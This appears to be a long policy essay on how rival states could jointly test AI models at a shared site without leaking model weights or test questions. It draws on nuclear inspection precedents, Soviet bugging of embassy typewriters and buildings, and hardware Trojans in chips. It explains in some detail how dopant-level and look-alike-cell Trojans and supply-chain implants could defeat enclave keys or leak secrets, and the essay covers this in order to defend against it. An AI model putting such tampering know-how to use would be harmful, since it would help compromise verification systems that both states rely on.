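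ABACC and the IAEA share cameras and other instruments, which saves some work. At four power stations, this equipment also reports to headquarters whether it still works, so technicians can fix a fault before anybody loses track of the nuclear material. A test site could use a similar signal to reveal a dead camera without sending footage abroad. The equipment should send this signal, like camera footage, only when the site holds no keys.

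### The screened centrifuges at Resende

A dispute over Brazil's uranium enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, is the nearest precedent for keeping a machine's design secret while proving how its owner uses it. The plant uses centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same kind of centrifuge can produce fuel for most power reactors, which need a few per cent uranium-235, and material for a bomb, which typically needs about 90 per cent.

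In early 2004, Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of its centrifuges. Inspectors who visited in April could monitor the uranium entering and leaving but could not see many centrifuge parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. Brazil said it feared industrial espionage. It claimed that its centrifuges were unique because magnets held the rotor at both ends, while other designs used a magnetic bearing at only one. A Brazilian quoted by Terra Daily linked the design to lower maintenance costs.

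The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* adds that Brazil was reportedly worried about having only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before an inspection. The IAEA replied that it needed to see the centrifuges to be sure of detecting any diversion. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge plants.

Inspectors can do much of the checking without seeing a centrifuge. Suppose 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium enter the plant. About 0.711 per cent of it, or 7.11 kilograms, is uranium-235. The operator declares 111 kilograms of fuel-grade product at 4 per cent and 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 per cent. These contain 4.44 and 2.67 kilograms of uranium-235, which add up to 7.11, so the account balances. Inspectors can confirm the figures by weighing the containers and analysing samples. If someone had removed 10 kilograms of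 the product, the account would be short by 10 kilograms of uranium, including 0.4 kilograms of uranium-235.

An operator could get around this calculation by feeding in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and removing a more highly enriched product the same way, and the declared account would still balance. The inspectors therefore had good reason to want to see the pipework, even if they didn't need to see the bearings.

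In October 2004, Brazil offered to show inspectors the pipes and valves and keep the rest behind panels. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that this would prove nobody was diverting material and still protect trade secrets. By late November, the IAEA had verified the plant's design but was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. The compromise apparently allowed Brazil to hide the bearings in the plant's first module. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA accepted the arrangement. The plant opened on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

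The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was more likely using the panels to hide where its centrifuge design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for the European consortium Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cited evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil. This doesn't prove that Brazil copied a Urenco design, but an inspector who can't see behind the panels can't rule it out. An owner state that hides part of its software from the examining state should expect similar suspicions, even if it is only protecting trade secrets.

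### Why a model is harder to account for

At a test site, the examining state could also watch what goes in and out while the model itself stays hidden. It could count the questions and limit the length of the answers. But the uranium account works because removing uranium leaves a shortfall, whereas a file can be copied without removing the original. If the owner state brings in a 1-terabyte model and the staff later erase 1 terabyte, the account balances whether or not somebody has made a copy. Accounting cannot check the score at all, because a false score of 3,100 out of 5,000 looks just like a true one.

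A joint agency could still keep strict accounts of physical items such as the 100 servers, every disk and memory module, and all the seals. This would make it harder to swap parts or smuggle out a disk, but it would not reveal a leak over a cable or by radio.

Secrecy is also simpler under ABACC. Its inspectors may learn something about a plant, but they bring no valuable secret of their own, whereas a state evaluating a rival's AI brings its test questions.

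ABACC borrows inspectors from industry, a practice that would have both benefits and risks for AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few of these engineers would take the pay cut, but an AI company might lend one for ten days a year. That engineer would then return to a competitor of the company whose model was tested. Borrowing engineers would be much safer if they inspected only the hardware and never saw the model's answers.

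### Trust that came before the agency

Argentina and Brazil had started to reconcile well before they founded ABACC, and their nuclear cooperation was already working when the agency took it over. Brazil began a secret nuclear weapons program in 1975 and abandoned it in the late 1980s. By then the two countries were issuing joint declarations on nuclear policy. In a declaration of November 1990, a copy of which is held by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, their presidents listed five of these from 1985 to 1988. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the 1990 declaration also created the common accounting system and started mutual inspections.

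Antonio Oliveira, an Argentine Secretary of ABACC, told the news agency IPS that the model could help in the Middle East, the Koreas, or India and Pakistan. He worked for the agency, so he was not a neutral judge, and in 2024 Gonzalez and colleagues still described the system's characteristics as unique in the world. The United States and China are closer to where Argentina and Brazil stood before 1985. Two states in that position would probably have to start with something smaller than a joint agency, such as visits to each other's empty test rooms.

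AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA. Two rivals that mainly want to reassure each other might manage without one, since each has a strong motive to catch the other cheating. Other countries would be less reassured, because the two could quietly agree to approve each other's dangerous models. An outside inspector could guard against this and help settle the facts when the commission is deadlocked. But it would also be one more party that could steal the models, so it should have to examine sensitive material on site, as the IAEA does when asked.

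### Who does the inspecting under other treaties

Most pairs of states have done without a joint agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database from Uppsala University in Sweden of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, and presented their findings after a research event in April 2026. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other directly 95 per cent of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, states used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

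If these figures cover all 99 mechanisms, the percentages fit only a split of 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral. Three of the bilateral mechanisms would then have used an institution, which is little evidence for judging how well joint agencies work. The figures also measure only what states chose, without showing whether it succeeded.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can organize mutual inspections themselves, but a large group can't easily do so. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, but for a treaty with many members. For rivals, having only two parties favours direct inspection, and ABACC is less of an exception than it seems, because although a joint body appoints its inspectors, each country nominates its own people and sends them to the other's plants.

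Direct inspection usually concerns things that one state owns and keeps, but a shared test site also needs somebody to employ the technicians, order spare parts and keep records that both states accept. A small joint secretariat could do that work, while each state sent its own guards and engineers to check the machines. The secretariat would need no access to model weights, test questions or keys, so an official from the rival state who held its top post for a year could delay tests or lose records, but could not read either state's secrets. If the Secretary and the Deputy both had to sign every schedule and purchase order, even that interference would be hard to hide.

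## Inspectors living at the other side's missile plants

A test site would need guards who stay, whereas ABACC's inspectors go home after a few days. In July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent a team to live near one of the other's missile plants and check what came out of the gates. The teams settled most disputes on the spot, but one over an American X-ray machine in March 1990 went to the two countries' foreign ministers.

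### Votkinsk and Magna

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (U.S. State Department, 1987) required the two states to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The right to watch the plant gates lasted up to 13 years, so it had expired long before the treaty lapsed in August 2019. By then the United States had withdrawn, citing Russian violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

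The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Its plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so an inspector who couldn't look inside the canister could mistake a banned missile for a permitted one. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official US history, explains how to tell them apart. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25's.

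The United States had no similar plant in production, but the treaty gave both sides equal rights. The Soviet team therefore went to a factory in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until 1987.

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident inspectors | Up to 30 Americans | Up to 30 Soviets |
| First team | 24 | 22 |
| Fence to patrol | 4.7 kilometres | About 3 kilometres |
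| Vehicles they could look into | Those with room for cargo at least 14 metres long | Those with room for cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres wide |
| How they checked missiles | X-ray images, and opening eight canisters a year | Looking at missile stages directly and measuring them |
| Permanent housing | Three dormitories beside the plant | Apartments in a town about 13 kilometres away |

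The US government created the On-Site Inspection Agency to run its side of the inspections. Up to 23 of the Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, according to the agency's history (On-Site Inspection Agency, 2019). They included engineers, electronics technicians, interpreters, medical staff and cooks. A few officers and officials from the agency led the team. In the first weeks, a duty officer and three inspectors were at the gate at any one time.

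### What the inspectors could check

Neither team could enter the plant it monitored. The treaty's inspection protocol (copy held by the Federation of American Scientists) required the host to declare large shipments before they reached the gate. At Votkinsk, the Soviet side gave at least 30 minutes' notice and said whether the vehicle carried a missile at least as big as an SS-20. The inspectors operated the traffic lights and barriers, measured each vehicle, and looked inside the long ones. If a vehicle held a missile, they could also measure and X-ray the missile's canister. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed the measurements, and each state kept an original of the monthly report.

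The protocol also allowed both teams to weigh vehicles, but in December 1989 the two states agreed not to weigh them and to open the long ones instead. The agreement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, also closely regulated patrols along the fence. Inspectors had to announce each patrol, and could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything through or over it. Their radios could work on only one agreed frequency, and the host could examine the radios at any time.

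Inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the plant for leisure, if their escorts agreed. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in February 1991, described the restrictions in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Thirty people lived on about a hectare. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave, the hosts often refused, and an escort always came along. The Soviet inspectors in Utah went to sports events and spoke at local clubs, also with escorts, but could not visit private homes.

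### Housing, power and equipment

Each host built the inspectors' permanent housing, and the inspecting state paid for it. The Soviets' apartments in Utah, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, cost $1.6 million. At Votkinsk, Soviet workers built the dormitories and an office building, and the Americans flew in the furniture. The host also supplied telephone lines to the embassy, emergency medical care, and drivers, who counted as escorts.

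The monitoring station at Votkinsk was more independent. Its approved equipment included transformers, batteries, and a 250-kilovolt-ampere generator with an automatic switch, so it evidently drew power from the Soviet grid and could change over to its own supply. This is a useful precedent for a test site, although 100 AI servers would need several such generators.

The memorandum set out how each state could bring in equipment for its monitoring station:

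1. At least ten days before delivery, the inspecting state sent a list of the contents, weight and size of the cargo, and said where each major item would go.
2. The host examined the cargo at the airport or at the plant. The inspectors could watch.
3. If the host examined it at the airport, the inspecting state repacked it and both states put seals on it. The inspecting state could observe every transfer between vehicles.
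4. At the plant, both sides checked the seals. The inspectors then opened the crates in front of an escort, and both sides signed an inventory.
5. The host could watch the installation, testing and use of the equipment. If anything turned out to be capable of functions that the treaty didn't require, the inspecting state had to take it out of the country.

Much of the American cargo had arrived before the two states signed these rules in December 1989. In January 1989 alone, ten American transport flights landed at the nearest large city, in temperatures of almost −40°C, and Soviet crews helped unload them. The rules didn't prevent an argument over the most sensitive machine.

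### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. A cable pulled the car past the beam to produce an image of the missile inside its canister. The Americans wanted to scan every missile that left Votkinsk because they feared that an SS-20 could leave in an SS-25 canister. The Soviets feared that the beam might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the image might reveal design details, according to former American inspector Justin Lifflander's recollection, *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015).

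The memorandum of December 1989 was supposed to protect the missile's design. The image could show only the second stage, with a short margin at either end, and only the missile's upper and lower edges. The Soviets could shield the rest. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two second stages would span about 28 pixels, enough for the Americans to tell them apart without a detailed picture.

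Radiation detectors on the railcar would show whether the beam had strayed outside the agreed area. If it had, the inspectors had to erase the image while the Soviets watched, and then scan again. The two states had not yet chosen a type of detector when they signed the memorandum, so they gave themselves three months after the installation to finish testing two candidates.

The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the machine ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about how the machine stored images on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together, and whether the X-rays were safe. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, who commanded the American team, answered that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized use of the machine.

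On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came through the gate. The Americans measured it and asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to put the car in the inspection building while their governments talked. According to Lifflander, they guarded it together, and the Soviet soldiers put down their rifles while the two groups threw a football around. He denies a claim in The Washington Post that the guards had drawn pistols on the Americans.

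The plant had its own reason to hurry, because its customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, fined it for late deliveries. Lifflander recalls that the Soviets put the bill at $27,000 and asked, half joking, whether the Americans would contribute.

On the evening of 9 March, the Soviets announced that the car would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Lifflander and his colleagues shone flashlights inside and saw the three stages that an SS-25 should have. The car then left, followed by two more missiles, which the Americans inspected by hand but could not scan.

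Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the Soviets wanted to be sure the machine recorded only what it needed to establish the missile's dimensions, and that the US administration feared conservative critics would use the dispute against new arms treaties.

Delegations from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk. They agreed on technical and procedural changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do everything the memorandum allowed. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning railcars. Lifflander says Washington classed the incident as an "ambiguity" in the treaty, not a violation.

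The right to open eight canisters a year probably helped to contain the crisis, because the Americans could check the first missile without the disputed machine. Two states sharing a test site could agree on a similar fallback, such as repeating a test on different hardware. They should also settle every question about how a machine stores data before the owner state releases its decryption key, because decrypted weights in a server's memory are at risk for as long as a dispute lasts, whereas the Soviets could safely leave the missile in its canister at Votkinsk.

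### Settling everyday problems

Smaller problems rarely got that far. The team leaders at Magna met every week, and those at Votkinsk talked often. Problems they could not settle went to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body in Geneva. The memorandum let the two sides use new procedures provisionally while the commission discussed them. Both states evidently found the system good enough to use again, since the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* provides for similar monitoring under their next missile treaty.

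Each side hosted the other's inspectors, which gave it a reason to treat them well. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues at Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves. But when the Soviets blocked CargoScan, the American X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the Americans had no matching right to withhold because the Soviets had no such machine at Magna.

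A third country that hosted both teams at a neutral site would have no guards of its own living with either rival, so neither rival could respond in kind if the host refused permits or delayed supplies. This is an argument for having two home rooms instead, one in each rival state, where each state hosts the other's guards.

### Spying and cost

The rules show that both states expected spying, though it is hard to judge how much the resident teams learned for their intelligence services, which don't publish such things. When inspectors travelled to their own embassy, hosts could search their baggage but not their papers. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, who ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, told reporters in Utah that escorts would accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." The first two American commanders at Votkinsk had been military attachés in Moscow,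 a job that normally includes collecting military information. The Americans there worked and slept in buildings that Soviet workers had put up, any of which could have contained microphones.

Long stays also created personal ties. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes lasting friendships and marriages. These ties made the work more pleasant, but a guard who falls in love with one of the host's interpreters is a security problem. A test site would need a rule for reporting such relationships, and shorter postings would make them less likely.

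The known costs were modest for a superpower. The Hughes contract was worth $1.8 million, and the apartments in Utah cost about $53,000 per resident, both in 1980s dollars. Transport, equipment and government staff were extra. Keeping four people at the gate day and night takes 672 working hours a week, or about 22 hours for each of 30 residents, who also had to cook, interpret, repair equipment and look after the sick. A test site in an ordinary city could manage with fewer people, since its guards could rent apartments and see local doctors.

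### What the two teams never had to share

The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles that needed a railcar at least 14 metres long. A gate like theirs at a test site could stop somebody from driving away with a server, but not from carrying out a memory card or sending a 32-byte key by radio. Missing a missile was also easier to correct than losing a model would be, because the treaty let inspectors visit missile bases, where they might still find the missile.

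The teams also kept their property separate. The missiles belonged to the Soviets and the X-ray machine, CargoScan, belonged to the Americans. The protocol forbade the host to interfere with the inspectors' equipment. A Soviet engineer who opened CargoScan might have been able to falsify its images, but would not have found an American secret comparable to the missile's design. In an AI test, by contrast, the server holds both states' secrets.

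The treaty did use joint custody for a few items. At each airport where inspectors entered the country, their equipment stayed in sealed containers in a storeroom that could be opened only with both sides present. CargoScan's radiation detectors also had a tamper-resistant container under joint control. Neither kind of equipment held both states' secrets, and the inspecting state could replace any suspicious-looking item without exposing either side's secrets.

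## Supplying hardware that both states can accept

Guards can watch a server only from the day it reaches them. By then many companies have handled its parts, and an intelligence service with influence over one of them could have altered the server. The two states can buy more servers than they need and take some apart to inspect them, but inspectors may miss a well-hidden change in a chip. The states could also run each test on several computers, so that each state trusts at least one, instead of looking for hardware that both trust.

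### From chip design to the locked rack

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical division of labour, in which different companies design parts of the chip, an outside factory (a foundry) makes it, and others package and distribute it. The paper treats each as a possible security risk. Building the chip into a server involves several more companies.

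| Step | Who has access | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Engineers, and suppliers of ready-made circuits and design software | Add a hidden function to every copy |
| Manufacture | Anyone who handles the design files, and the foundry's staff | Change a few transistors or small circuits |
| Packaging and testing | The packaging company, and whoever writes the secret numbers into the chip | Keep a copy of the chip's keys |
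| Server assembly | The assembler, and makers of memory, disks, fans and power supplies | Add or swap a component |
| Firmware | The makers of the server and of its parts | Add a hidden function, even years later in an update |
| Shipping and storage | Carriers, distributors and customs officers | Fit an implant in a chosen server |
| Repair | Technicians and suppliers of spare parts | Replace a clean part with an altered one |

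Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the design files may be enough to alter a chip. The attacker could work at the foundry or intercept the files on their way there, and the foundry would then build the altered chip in its normal production. A change to the design files usually affects every chip made from them. A customs officer can alter only the servers that pass through the warehouse, but can choose the ones addressed to the test site.

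Scher and Thiergart describe the AI chip supply chain as narrow and suitable for monitoring. However, their main concern is knowing where the chips are, and counting chips as they leave the factory won't reveal whether a transistor has been changed.

Firmware is the built-in software that runs a component. A server's processors, disks, network cards and power supplies contain firmware. So does a small separate computer on the main circuit board, which lets administrators restart or update the server remotely and runs even when the rest of the server is off. Attestation usually covers only some of this firmware. The two states could read the rest directly from the memory chips and compare it with an agreed copy. They shouldn't read it through the component itself, because an altered component could return a clean copy.

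The states would be wise to buy spare parts at the same time as the servers and inspect them the same way. If 5 per cent of the 100 servers fail each year, the site will need about 25 replacements over five years. If the states order these one at a time, an attacker only has to wait for a failure, or cause one, and then tamper with a single package.

### Sixteen typewriters in Moscow

Soviet intelligence carried out an attack of this kind on American typewriters. From about 1976 to 1984, 16 IBM Selectrics at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad contained hidden transmitters. Maneki (2012) describes the attack in *Learning from the Enemy*, a history for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service.

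A Selectric prints with a ball that turns to the right letter and strikes the paper. The Soviets put magnets on the six metal arms that control the ball and hid sensors in a nearby metal bar. Each keystroke moved the arms in a pattern, which the device recorded as four bits. After eight characters, it sent them in a short radio burst. The bursts used the same frequency band as Soviet television, and the listeners could switch the device off when American search teams were around.

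Soviet intelligence most likely altered the typewriters while customs officials had them. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install the device in half an hour.

The Americans missed a chance to find the devices in 1978, when a technician examined some typewriters. The implants ran on batteries at the time, but he assumed that an implant would draw power from the typewriter, so he X-rayed only the motor and parts of the power supply.

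Five years later, an ally found a Soviet device in its own embassy equipment and warned the United States. According to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption, the ally was France and the device was in a teleprinter. In 1984 the NSA replaced about ten tons of equipment at the US embassy in Moscow and took the old machines back to the United States. About 25 people searched them, comparing X-ray images of each item with images of a known standard. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar. The next morning his colleagues were still arguing over whether this was a bug, because some typewriters had memory, which could explain the extra circuits.

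A server has far more circuits than a typewriter, so inspectors would need a very good reference to know which ones belong there. The NSA opened and X-rayed its replacement machines before shipping them under seal, so it could later check them for changes. Two states could do this with every server and spare part. They would also need to keep better records than the embassy, whose staff destroyed theirs every two years. The FBI later could not find out who had used the bugged typewriters or where they had been kept.

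Maneki adds that the Soviets forbade their own staff to use electric typewriters for classified documents. The United States has also tampered with equipment in transit. An internal NSA document from 2010, which journalists published in 2014, describes how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed implants and sent the packages on to the customers.

### The embassy with microphones in its walls

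Soviet intelligence also hid listening devices in the materials for a new American embassy office building in Moscow. Construction started in 1979, with Soviet workers doing much of the work and Soviet factories casting concrete parts off site, where Americans could not watch. The United States stopped construction in 1985, after inspectors found the devices in the structure.

Maneki describes the building as "riddled with bugs" and says the US government eventually rejected it. After years of argument over whether to demolish it, American workers removed the top two floors and replaced them with four secure ones. The embassy moved into the building in 2000, 21 years after construction began.

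If the two states suspect tampering, they can replace a server much more easily than a wall. A host that pours the concrete or lays the pipes for a test site can hide devices that neither visiting state will find without tearing the building apart. The two states could instead bring their own test room as a prefabricated metal box and set it up in an empty hall, with enough space above, below and on every side for guards to inspect it. They would then not have to trust the host's walls, though they would still depend on the host for power and cooling.

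### China's questions about Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would have required exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The regulator also said that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as mature.

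Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer publicly stated that they had no "kill switches" either, and argued that hackers could exploit any such function. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September, according to press reports, they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November they reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. That month Nvidia presented optional software that lets data centre operators monitor their own chips, including their location.

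China also wants to promote its own chip makers, so it's hard to tell how much of this was fear of backdoors. The United States has kept equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of its telephone networks on similar grounds. Two states that distrust each other's suppliers in ordinary trade are unlikely to accept a manufacturer's assurances about the machines that will hold their secrets.

### How to trust an instrument that measures a warhead

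Arms control researchers face the same problem when they design instruments to inspect nuclear warheads. An inspector could use the gamma rays from plutonium to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed system that takes the measurement, analyses it, and shows only a green or red light.

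Both sides then have to trust the system. The inspector needs authentication, the assurance that the green light reflects the actual result and isn't just wired to a battery. The warhead's owner needs certification, the assurance that the system neither stores nor transmits the measurement.

Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites two American systems as precedents. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed version of a measurement and compares it with one from a reference object.

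Two international projects developed the idea further:

- In the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. The instrument would confirm that a container held plutonium, that its composition was suitable for weapons, and that there was more than an agreed amount.
- The UK-Norway Initiative began in 2007. The two countries built an information barrier together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and may not learn how to make them. In an exercise in 2009, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain the inspector, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium.

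Neither project led to inspections of real warheads under a treaty.

The owner can't let an inspector take away a device that has measured a warhead, so the inspector can't authenticate the device by taking it apart after use. The two sides can instead build several identical copies. The inspector randomly picks some to dismantle at home and one to use on the warhead, and the owner picks others for its own checks. Whoever builds the copies can't know in advance which one the inspector will use.

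An AI test makes both tasks harder, because each state needs both kinds of assurance about the same machine. The machine is also much more complicated. Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier around a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, of the type used in the Apple II computer. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust have succeeded only for extremely simple chips.

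### Choosing servers by lot

The same random choice works for servers. Suppose a supplier delivers N servers, somebody has altered k of them, and the two states take n apart. The chance that at least one altered server is in the sample is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all n servers in the sample are clean.

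If 5 of 100 servers have been altered and the states take apart 20 chosen at random, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one altered server. If only one server has been altered, the chance is 20 per cent, and the states would have to take apart 90 servers to raise it to 90 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of discovery would deter a state from falsifying a result only if the state would lose more than four times as much by being caught as it hoped to gain.

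Whoever finds an implant also has to be able to tell who planted it. The Soviets had handled the typewriters, so the Americans had little doubt who was responsible. An implant in a server with parts from ten countries could have been added in any of them.

The states should also use the lot to choose the servers. Two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each can hold the 1-terabyte model. If the states draw two of the 100 servers and reject attestation reports from all the others, an attacker who has altered one server has a 2 per cent chance of getting it into the test. With five altered servers, the chance of getting at least one in is about 10 per cent. The states should keep using the same two servers for as long as they can, because if they drew a new pair for each of 50 tests, a single altered server would have a 64 per cent chance of taking part at least once.

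Neither state should be able to influence the draw. Each can choose a long random number in secret and give the other the number's hash. After exchanging hashes, they reveal the numbers and add them, and the sum determines which servers they pick. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, because a new number would not match the hash it gave.

The formula gives only the chance that an altered server is in the sample. If a laboratory recognizes half of the altered servers it examines, the chance of discovery falls from 68 to 41 per cent with five altered servers, and from 20 to 10 per cent with one. Cankaya states that a similar calculation assumes every check finds a flaw if there is one. That assumption is badly wrong for some changes to a chip.

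### A change that microscopes miss

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip. Becker and colleagues designed one that changes only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements in silicon that make a transistor work. Swapping one type of dopant for another in a few places can make an inverter, which should turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, always output 1. Because the Trojan adds no parts and leaves the wires and the circuit's shape unchanged, the usual electron microscope images look normal.

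They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which is supposed to produce unpredictable 128-bit numbers. The Trojan sets most of the generator's internal bits to fixed values that the attacker knows. The output still passes the chip's self-test and a standard set of US government tests for randomness, because the generator encrypts its internal state before releasing a number, and encrypted data look random.

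Such a Trojan could defeat an enclave, because the enclave uses random numbers to create its keys. With only 32 unpredictable bits, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. A host that had recorded the encrypted traffic could then search for the enclave's keys, even though every seal and attestation report would still be in order.

A reader of the forum version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* objected that testing a chip's random numbers would expose this particular attack. A test designed for it probably would, because the Trojan leaves only 4.3 billion possible outputs. The first repeat should appear after about 80,000 numbers, whereas an uncompromised generator would practically never repeat. But the standard tests missed the Trojan, and an inspector would have to think of the right test for every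 circuit an attacker might choose.

Dorschel and colleagues found another change that is hard to see, which is swapping one standard circuit for a lookalike. Designers assemble chips from a library of these small circuits, called cells. In electron microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing, the team found pairs of cells in each generation that look the same or almost the same but have different functions. Most of the pairs have exactly opposite functions. The team used such swaps to design a backdoor for a small open-source processor that gives an attacker privileges reserved for trusted software.

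The newest of the four generations had the most look-alike cells, and today's AI chips are several generations newer. Designers can prevent these swaps by avoiding look-alike cells, which adds little chip area and barely reduces speed. That would help with a chip made specially for test sites, but not with servers the two states buy off the shelf.

Better microscopy might reveal some of these changes. Special methods can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging a whole chip this way to be costly and difficult. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the layer where the wires meet the transistors cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer. Taking good images of that connecting layer also destroys the chip.

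Taking apart 20 servers, or even all 100, doesn't help if the laboratory can't recognize the change. Choosing servers by lot doesn't help either if the foundry has built the Trojan into every chip. Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice, which could mean nobody had built one or nobody had found one.

### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build powerful chips that two rival states can both trust. The alternative is the set of three computers from Cankaya's auditing room, of which the owner state, the examining state and a third party each trust one. They could also run a test at a neutral site, which would go like this:

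1. Optical splitters copy the weights, the questions and the agreed software to all three computers. A splitter is just glass fibres fused together, so both states can check it under a microscope.
2. Each computer puts the questions to the model and calculates the score, which may leave only if all three agree.
3. Equipment belonging to the owner state converts the outgoing light signal into electricity and back into light, which removes anything hidden in the light itself. It can also delay the signal at random, so that the timing carries no message. The examining state's computer receives a copy of the new signal and checks that the score is still the same.

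This arrangement lets each state believe any score that leaves the room, as long as its own computer is sound. Suppose the true score is 3,100 out of 5,000, and somebody has rigged two of the computers to report 4,900. The third reports 3,100, so the scores don't match and none leaves the room.

Cankaya wants the three computers to have different hardware and software from different supply chains, so that they don't share a weakness. If all three contained the same chip with the same Trojan, they could produce the same false score. Using different supply chains is hard because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

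Cankaya describes a way to audit past work using chips that nobody trusts. A small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs and compares the chip's answer with the one the owner has already declared. The chip never receives the declared answer, so it can't copy it. But when two states test a new model, there is no declared answer, and they need different chips to expose a false answer.

Different chips can also produce different outputs without any tampering, because they may round numbers in a different order. To get identical outputs, the states have to fix or record details such as the software versions, how the model is divided among the chips, and how many questions the chips process at once. Another reader of the forum version objected that one unpredictable component can prevent an exact repetition. Cankaya replied that popular software for running models already gives repeatable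 results, and the reader conceded the point for running models but not for training them. Most tests only run the model, so this problem looks solvable, though the solution would make the tests somewhat slower.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because all three computers have to hold the decrypted weights and the questions. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of containing an implant, independently of the others. The chance that all three do is about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 14 per cent, and one is enough to leak a secret if it can get a signal out. This estimate is also too optimistic, because each state has to assume that the other has rigged its own computer, which will handle both states' secrets.

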